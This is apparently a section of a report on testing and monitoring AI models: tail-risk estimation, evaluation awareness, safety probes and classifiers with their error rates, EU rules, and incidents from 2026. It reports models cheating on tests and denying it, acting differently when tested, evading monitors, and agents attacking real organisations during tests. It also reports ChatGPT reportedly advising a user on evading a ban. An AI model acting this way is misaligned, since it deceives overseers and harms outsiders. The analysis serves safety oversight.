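To support a claim of fewer than one failure a day, the provider would need about 3 billion tests without a failure, which is as many outputs as its users would receive in three days. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 4.7 billion. People could not check that many outputs, and a program that wrongly flagged one output in a million would raise 3,000 false alarms in 3 billion tests.

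### Why tests rarely resemble real use

The formula assumes that the provider draws its test questions at random from those that users will ask. Before release, the new model has no users, so the best substitute is conversations with an earlier model. But people will ask a more capable model for new things, and anyone who wants a harmful answer will try another approach after a refusal.

The questions may not be independent either. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 questions from 100 templates by changing the patient's name and age. If the chatbot gets all the versions of a template right or all of them wrong, the tester has effectively run only 100 tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%.

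A test result also depends on how the requests are worded and on chance. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. They first took one answer per request, with the model choosing the most likely word at each step. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. The rate for the best of the five, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 18%.

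A program graded these answers, and its mistakes could inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of the requests by mistake. But it flagged only 18% of the requests for Olmo, so its error rate is probably much lower, unless it misjudges some models' refusals more often than others'.

The researchers also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. The worst rewording of a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Testing only the original wording would not have revealed this risk.

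### Estimating failures too rare to see

Drawing 10,000 answers to every test question is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with *importance sampling*, a standard method for studying rare events. They altered the model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then drew k answers from the unsafe version and gave each harmful one a smaller weight:

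estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The sum runs over the k answers. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the chance that the original model would write it, and q(x) is the chance that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer.

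These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can use it only if the provider agrees or has published the weights. The researchers tested it only on small models, with single questions and no intermediate reasoning.

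This gives the risk for one question, but a provider also needs to know the highest risk among all the questions it has not tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led study, proposed a way to forecast this from a small sample.

One forecasting method starts with the probability that each test question draws out a harmful answer, even if it never did so in the test. Suppose this probability is 10<sup>−6</sup> for the worst question in 100 and 10<sup>−4</sup> for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, it reaches about −2.7 for the worst question in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The worst question in 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although no question in the test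 had a probability close to that.

In the paper's terms, each question has a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is now the probability of the harmful answer. S is the share of questions that score above ψ. Among the riskiest questions, the two should be related by a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores and extended the line to rarer questions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

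To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely the tested models were to reply to each request with a particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. In a smaller trial that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

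Jones and colleagues assumed that the test questions and the later ones came from the same source. They also never forecast for more than a thousand times as many questions as they had sampled. Within that range, a provider could use 1,000 tests to forecast for a million uses, but not for a billion.

Later tests of this approach have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues used their own risk estimates to accurately predict the worst case among requests they had held back. But the test was easy because they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, which left rewordings of nearly every request in both groups.

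In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

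Much of the difficulty comes from rare kinds of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while ten billion uses will contain about 100. Even careful extrapolation from the ordinary prompts gives little information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves to be more predictable. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and about 3 on the real prompts. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by moving the harmful words later in its reply. A regulator that accepted such forecasts would need to check them against measurements the provider had not used in training.

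For now, a forecast is more useful for warning of serious failures than for ruling them out. The provider has good reason to delay the release if the forecast predicts such failures at the expected number of uses, but a forecast of none may only mean that the test missed a rare kind of question.

### Answers the model has already seen

Public test questions spread through papers, forums and code repositories, so a developer that trains a model on web text can include them by accident. The model may then reproduce the answer to a question it could not have solved.

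Leaked test questions make a model look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous abilities, which may lead the provider to add an unnecessary safeguard. In a test of safe behaviour, they make the model look safer than it is, because it has learned how to respond to those particular requests.

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot 1,000 questions about drug doses, and 400 of them were in its training data. The chatbot gets all 400 right but gets 5% of the other 600 wrong. The tester counts 30 errors and reports an error rate of 3%, while patients, whose questions are new, get wrong answers 5% of the time. The tester could discover this by writing 1,000 new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the results, although a difference between 3% and 5% would only just be statistically significant in samples of that size.

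Some models can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes the blocklist the company used for Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard questions. Keeping questions secret helps against both problems, but only until a provider has seen enough of them to train on similar ones.

A model may also exploit a flaw in the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Counting solved tasks may therefore overstate a model's hacking skill, so evaluators also need to examine how the model reached its answers.

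### How hard the testers tried

If testers find no dangerous ability, they may only have stopped too early. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, uses more computing power the longer it works, so testers usually cap the number of tokens it may process. In 2026 AISI ran leading models with much higher caps than usual and published the results in *More compute, more capability*.

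Models solved about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

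AISI also estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A provider that set a risk tier at eight hours of expert work could therefore place the same model well below or well above that tier, depending on how many tokens the test allowed.

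Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a test with a fixed token budget that was adequate for last year's model may badly understate what this year's can do. Over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Extra computing power did not help on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. For the chatbot that answers dose questions, choosing better test questions would probably matter much more than a larger computing budget.

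The practical remedy is to test at several budgets and report the score at each. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. The EU's Code already calls on testers to draw out abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, but that is hard to do in an evaluation of 20 working days. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. State-backed hackers can afford more attempts than most evaluators, and the price per token keeps falling.

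### Models that recognise a test

Unlike pumps, language models can behave differently when they are being tested, a problem researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three families tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

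These figures show what the models can recognise when asked. They do not show how often a model notices a test unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. The ranking can also change with the mixture of records, because every model that Li and colleagues used as a judge rated text written by Claude models as more like real use.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

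There is growing evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), earlier studies found that models which mention a test in their reasoning also refuse more often and get inflated safety scores. Other researchers changed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and how readily the models complied with harmful requests also changed. These experiments are stronger evidence, because the earlier correlation might arise simply because harmful requests look more like tests.

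*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts in an environment designed to tempt it to. When the instructions began with a sentence explaining that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%, so an inspector who had announced the test would have seen about a fifth of the cheating. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

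In its own audits, Anthropic has also used a judge program to review readings of its models' internal activity and score whether recognising a test had influenced a concrete choice. The program found this influence in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because without that information a reader cannot tell whether to trust the model more or less than its test results suggest.

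A model that thinks it is being tested might behave well because it expects to be graded, or recklessly because it assumes that no real person can be hurt. AISI had to consider the second possibility after agents took what its *Incident Report* calls "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a hacking test in July 2026. CyberScoop reported that two models took 19 malicious actions across 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to insert harmful code into a real open-source project. In early August the researchers were not yet sure how far the agents had believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

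Evaluators cannot rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant but "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A law that requires an outside evaluation should allow for a refusal to judge, and should not let a provider count it as a pass.

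More realistic tests help. In November 2025 AISI built a simulated workplace for a coding agent inside an AI company, and models much less often considered that they might be in a test than they did in the standard version. But realism has a limit, because the most convincing test gives an agent real accounts and access to the open internet, and the incident in July shows the risk of doing so.

### What a pass supports

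Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model designs a working attack on a computer system once, without cheating, it has that ability, however many times other testers fail to get the same result. A conclusion that a model lacks an ability always depends on how hard testers looked for it.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A test of online influence campaigns was inconclusive because the model scored near the top of the scale and the people it was supposed to persuade were simulated.

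A test can also show that the provider has fixed a known failure. If the chatbot used to get 20 of 1,000 children's doses wrong, and after retraining it answers all 1,000 new questions of the same kind correctly, its error rate on such questions is probably below 0.3%. The questions have to be new, or the chatbot may have learned only the old answers. The result is little evidence of how well the chatbot handles doses for patients with kidney disease, and it doesn't show whether the retraining damaged something else.

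A test cannot rule out that someone will find a harmful use for a general-purpose model, because the tester would have to think of every use in advance. Developers sell these models because customers will find uses that the developers did not think of.

Supporters of compulsory testing can reply that an imperfect test still catches many faults, and this is true of common ones. At the rate seen in AISI's incident, about one run in 12, roughly 35 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. But Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. To have the same chance of finding a fault that rare before release, testers would need at least 30,000 tests, even if the tests closely resembled the staff's real work. This is one reason to keep monitoring a model's outputs after testing ends.

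Testing also creates evidence of what the provider knew, which an investigator can later establish from a dated record of the model version, the questions, the computing budget and the answers. A regulator can use the same record to compare one version with the next, since a flaw in the test that affects both versions equally will not hide a change for the worse. That comparison fails if the newer version is better at recognising tests, so the record should include a measure of how well each version recognises them, as Li and colleagues recommend.

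The reply is much weaker when a provider or regulator treats a pass as permission to drop other precautions. A chatbot that is wrong about one dose in 10,000 may be acceptable on a ward where a pharmacist checks the prescriptions. But if a model helps someone build a biological weapon even once, the result could be a catastrophe, so a low failure rate provides little reassurance. A provider that is unsure of its test results should keep the safeguards it would use if the model could give that help. Anthropic did roughly this when it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

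## Monitoring outputs after release

Tests before release miss many rare faults, so a provider also needs to check what its model produces once people are using it. The provider can then stop some harmful answers and find out why the model gave them.

Output monitoring goes further than the reports an infusion pump's maker collects after the sale, because the provider checks what the model writes, often before the user reads it. Providers can do this when the model runs on their own computers.

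### One answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to improve a method for producing a toxin, and the model starts to answer.

Long before monitoring begins, the provider has to write down what counts as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier with open weights, calls this document a constitution. The constitution divides harms into narrow subcategories and pairs harmful examples with harmless ones that lie just across the boundary. For example, it might pair a request for a better way to produce a toxin with a question about how the toxin damages nerves. The developers train the classifier on these examples. The classifier returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and the most likely category of harm. The provider's software can then allow the request, block it, pass it to another model or queue it for human review.

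The first check must take little compute because it runs on every request and answer. Several companies now use a *probe* for this. For each token, a language model produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), calculates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. The researchers average the score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.

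If the score for the toxin answer passes a threshold, a slower check begins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this check for the company's higher-risk uses. The system pauses the output to the user while a second model, a "safety reasoner", determines which kind of prohibited help, if any, the answer contains. The system then blocks the answer or resumes the output.

A software firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model cannot use a probe, because it has no access to the model's activations. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a paper from a chip start-up, makes this point in a survey of current safeguards. The firm must instead run a separate guard model that reads the text. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, one such tool, checks an answer in chunks of 200 tokens by default. Larger chunks mean fewer checks,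 but the user waits longer for the first words.

Both checks miss some harmful answers. To find them, the provider needs people to read a sample of the answers that got through, as well as the flagged ones.

The provider can also examine what else the user has done. According to OpenAI, accounts that reach a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. Depending on the result, the company may monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more of the user's requests, restrict the user's access to the model's biological or hacking abilities, or ban the account.

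The provider has to log the request, the answer, the model version, the scores and the decision for later investigation. If the toxin answer reached the user, an investigator can tell from the log whether the classifier gave it a low score or the threshold was too high.

The last step is to fix the faults that monitoring finds. HaloGuard's developers trace a missed example to its subcategory and generate more training data for that subcategory, on both sides of the boundary between harmful and harmless content. A provider can also retrain the main model to refuse such requests, but must then check that the retraining has not damaged anything else. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations with real users, so a failure found in monitoring can become a test for the next version.

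Monitoring outputs with classifiers works much better for dangerous subjects than for ordinary mistakes. A hospital discharge letter that lists ten times the right dose looks almost the same as a correct one, and a classifier trained to recognise content about weapons or hacking will not flag it. To catch such errors, the hospital's software firm would have to compare each dose with a database of medicines, or have a pharmacist check a sample of letters.

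### Conversations, accounts and agents

Checking answers one at a time fails when each step of a harmful project looks innocent. Someone planning violence, for example, may never reveal the plan in any single message. OpenAI acknowledges, in its description of the threats it prepares for, that a user can spread a harmful project over many requests, sessions and accounts.

A provider can respond by having the classifier read the whole conversation. OpenAI also has a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gives its monitors more surrounding context for accounts it considers high-risk. These checks are more informative than a check on one answer, but the provider has to know which conversations belong to the same person and keep some record of the earlier ones.

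Agents are also harder to monitor because the harm may lie in a command the agent runs rather than in anything it writes to the user. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. In one simulated session, a user asks an agent to overwrite a company's financial ledger and presents this as a routine step in closing down a billing system. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's command. Kimi K3, a general language model that the researchers gave the same monitoring task, flagged neither.

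To stop an agent in time, the monitor also has to find where the harm begins. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk separately. A probe trained on these labels was better at locating the harm than one trained on a single label for each session, but worse at recognising which sessions were harmful. The probe trained on chunks is more useful for blocking a command, and the one trained on whole sessions is more useful for deciding which accounts to review.

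OpenAI runs another monitor to detect agents that go beyond their instructions, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep. It reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance. Some requests reach the model without anything identifying their conversation. The monitor can still check these one by one and send an alert, but it cannot connect them or pause the conversation automatically.

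Reading the agent's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told the model to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI also found that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, a regulator should not accept a monitor that depends on the model's written reasoning as the only safeguard.

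### Why most alarms are false

Let p be the share of outputs that are harmful, r the share of harmful outputs that a classifier catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Real alarms then make up rp of all outputs and false alarms make up f(1 − p), so the share of alarms that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a provider's models produce a billion outputs a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful outputs, but it also raises about a million false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real, even though it classifies about 99.9% of outputs correctly.

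Suppose the flagged outputs go to a second check, which catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's, 8,100 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones remain.

| Outputs in one day | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 10,000 | About 1 billion | |
| Flagged by the first check | 9,000 | About 1 million | 0.9% |
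| Flagged by both checks | 8,100 | About 10,000 | 45% |

If each alarm takes a reviewer five minutes, the provider would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days to handle the alarms from the first check, but only about 190 to handle those that remain after the second. But the second check also releases 900 harmful outputs that the first had caught, which raises the number reaching users to 1,900 a day.

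The result depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If 1 output in 10 million is harmful, the same two checks produce only 81 real alarms and still about 10,000 false ones. A provider looking for attempts to build biological weapons may well be in this position.

It also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both react to the word "toxin", for example, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. If it wrongly confirms 10% of them instead of 1%, about 100,000 false alarms remain, and only 7.5% of the alarms are real. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that several classifiers gave to the same attempts to get round the safeguards. A probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, which suggests that a probe is a good partner for a text classifier. But their scores were still correlated, so multiplying the two error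 rates together would not give a reliable combined rate.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to find what the monitor has missed. With 1,900 harmful outputs among a billion released ones, reviewers would have to read more than 500,000 random outputs to expect to find one. Reading the outputs that look most suspicious is far more efficient. If a rough filter could pick out a million outputs that contained half of the missed ones, a sample of 10,000 from that million would include nine or ten. OpenAI's LASER method, described on its *Alignment Research Blog*, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose informative conversations for evaluation. A provider should still read some random outputs, because the filter may miss the same kinds of harmful output as the monitor.

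Choosing the threshold is partly a value judgement, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more harmful outputs through. When Google DeepMind's researchers set a threshold for their probes, they weighted the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that real attacks are very rare and that the company almost never wants to flag ordinary traffic. That is a reasonable choice for a company, but it also determines how many attacks will get through, so a regulator would want to know about it.

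### Published error rates and costs

The first classifiers of this kind needed a lot of extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which presented Anthropic's system, estimated how much from a random sample of 1,000 real exchanges. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, the system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse a further 0.38% of live requests. Across 10,000 synthetic attempts to get round the safeguards, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

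Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a probe screens traffic and sends some of it to a separate classifier. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of requests to be refused. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report Anthropic's estimate that such a system adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

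At a billion exchanges a day, those rates would mean 55 million second checks and 500,000 refusals. If 1 exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 10,000 of those refusals (2%) could be justified. The real share may be lower because the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. False refusals probably also affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a toxicologist is likely to see more refusals than a novelist.

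Kramár and colleagues published error rates on several kinds of traffic for probes designed to detect requests for help with hacking. The results informed the probes that Google has since put into its Gemini products. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the same task.

| Traffic | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
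| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long conversations about security | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short harmful requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests within very long inputs | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmful requests that a language model disguised in a story | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

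The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, Flash, and does about as well overall. It does worst on harmful requests that another model has disguised in a story, missing more than two in five of them. It also misses about one in four conversations that become harmful over several turns. When Flash judged only the 8% or so of cases where the probe was unsure, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

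The table also shows that a regulator would learn little from a single accuracy figure. The probe's false-alarm rate is about ten times higher for people who ask harmless questions about security, many of whom are trying to protect their own systems, than for ordinary programmers.

Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in agents' sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3. At that setting, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in a difficult test set and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The detection rate is probably somewhat inflated because Alfano and colleagues left out the chunks that their labelling model could not clearly classify, which are likely to be the hardest.

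The paper's abstract reports that monitoring reduced the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but the probe ran on a fifth chip beside the four that ran the model, so the company would have to pay for 25% more chips. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. This is still a modest slowdown for a check on every token.

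OpenAI's system card includes results from SecureBio, an outside evaluator, for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. The model refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, and 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The figures combine the model's own refusals with those of the monitors, so the effect of monitoring alone cannot be determined from them. OpenAI also warned before the release that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

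For firms that have to use a separate guard model, the choice of guard matters a great deal. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested four public ones, though they were also presenting guards of their own. On the prompts in WildGuardTest, a widely used test, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 71.1 and the smaller Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B had 89.2. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are real. These scores do not carry over to real use, because test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful items than ordinary traffic, and the share of alarms that are real falls sharply when harm is rare.

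### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate monitoring duties for high-risk systems and for systemic-risk models. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and must have a written plan for doing so. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Deployers, such as hospitals, have a similar duty for the logs they control. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 for the listed uses.

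The provider of a systemic-risk model must already track, document and report serious incidents. A provider that has signed the European Commission's Code of Practice must also assess risks continuously throughout the model's life, including by monitoring it after release. According to the Code's preamble, a provider cannot wait for an incident before it starts keeping records, because the relevant information is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time the provider hears of the harm.

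None of these rules sets a share of harmful outputs that a provider must catch or expressly requires it to check every output. A provider could meet much of the duty by studying complaints, error reports and a sample of conversations. Mökander and colleagues treated the monitoring plans in the draft Act as a form of auditing, whose main purpose is to show that behaviour meets a baseline fixed in advance. Without such a baseline, an official can verify that the provider is monitoring outputs but has no agreed way to judge whether the monitoring is good enough.

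A law that put general-purpose models in a high-risk class might require the provider to report its monitor's detection rate (r) and false-alarm rate (f) separately for each serious harm and each main kind of traffic, at the threshold it uses in practice. If the law also set a minimum r, it would need to limit false alarms too, because a provider could otherwise meet the minimum by flagging nearly everything. The Chinese standard limits needless refusals for the same reason.

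The Code's safety chapter also applies to models, not to the products built on them, although it tells providers to consider the surrounding software where they can foresee it. A model's provider may see every request a hospital's chatbot sends and still not know that a pharmacist corrects the doses afterwards. The hospital knows about the corrections, which are some of the best evidence that the model makes mistakes. If only the provider had a duty to monitor, it would miss these corrections unless the hospital had an easy way to report them.

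### Who reads the logs

The conversations most useful to an investigator are often the most private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and crimes. When a hospital uses a chatbot to write discharge letters, those letters contain the medical details of patients who never agreed to use it.

An automatic classifier intrudes less on privacy than a human reader, since it can score an answer and then discard it. But people still have to decide the difficult cases, and OpenAI reserves manual review for certain cases after automated review. The number of cases sent to people can be quite small. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that the company's monitor for its own staff's coding agents analysed tens of millions of sessions in five months and sent about 1,000 to people for review, many of which were deliberate tests.

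How long the provider should keep its logs depends on what it wants to find. It can block a dangerous answer without storing anything, but it needs three months of records to find a user who has spread a project over three months. The longer it keeps them, the more a thief could steal and the more a court could order it to hand over.

A provider could keep only the conversations that both checks have flagged. In the worked example, it would keep about 18,100 of a billion outputs a day, but more than half of those would come from people who had asked for nothing harmful. The provider would also delete the 1,900 harmful outputs that reached users, which it most needs for improving the monitor.

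Some business customers buy a promise that the provider will store nothing, which OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention. A hospital, for example, has good reasons to want this. OpenAI keeps the promise even when its monitor stops an agent, so it cannot always explain to the customer in detail what went wrong. Without storage, a provider can check single answers almost as well, but its checks on accounts become much weaker.

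Letting the customer hold identifying information can reduce the loss of privacy from monitoring. A firm that serves many people through OpenAI's models can attach a code, called a safety identifier, to each person's requests. OpenAI can then act against one person instead of cutting off the whole firm. If the code is not a name or an email address, only the firm needs to know who the person is. Customers can also ask for automatic alerts and have their own security staff investigate them.

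Another partial answer is to analyse conversations in bulk. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries, and a second model gives each group a title, such as "questions about children's doses". The provider's staff see the titles and sizes of the groups but not the conversations, and the program deletes any group too small to hide an individual. Anthropic introduced a system like this, called Clio, in 2024.

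Bulk analysis works well for finding common problems. If thousands of people started asking the hospital chatbot about the same wrong dose, a new group would appear, even if nobody had written a classifier for that error. But it is poor at finding rare dangers, because a single person planning an attack will either go unnoticed in a larger group or belong to one that the program deletes. The summaries can also leak private details if the first model fails to remove them. Bulk analysis can therefore replace much of the routine reading of logs, but a provider still needs individual records for the few cases that might lead to grave harm.

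### Two failures in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems during a test of their hacking skills, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had an adequate monitor but was not using it where the agents were working. It paused some training for two weeks and afterwards extended monitoring to all internal use of Astra models with tools. The monitor now alerts staff who can stop the work.

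A law based on product safety would need to start the monitoring duty when the provider first gives a model internet access. Unlike an infusion pump, which does little harm before it leaves the factory, an AI agent with internet access can injure outsiders during testing. A duty that began only when the model went on sale would have had no effect in this case.

The second case concerns ChatGPT and a mass shooting in February 2026 at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In September the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province alleges that the company's safety systems had flagged the account months before the attack (The Yeshiva World, *OPENAI SUED*, 2026). It filed the case in California, and *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before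 Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that it accuses OpenAI of never delivering the reforms it promised after the shooting. As of these reports, no court had ruled on the claims.

A few days later, an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had reportedly given the shooter tips on how to avoid another account ban, and OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the attack (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" about the company (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

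If the province's account is correct, the classifier worked and the later steps failed. A ban closes an account, but the same person can open another one. Under OpenAI's current policy, as summarised in The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. To do that reliably, it has to recognise a person across accounts, which means collecting and keeping more information about all users. The reported tips suggest a gap that is simpler to close, because advice on evading a ban is easy to describe in a written definition of harm. A monitor that checked for such advice could have shown that someone was trying to return.

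Whether OpenAI should have gone to the police is a separate question about the rules for reporting. But a provider could not sensibly report every account its monitors flag, because even after two good checks, more than half of the alarms in the worked example are about people who have done nothing wrong.

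## From a harmful output to a regulator's decision

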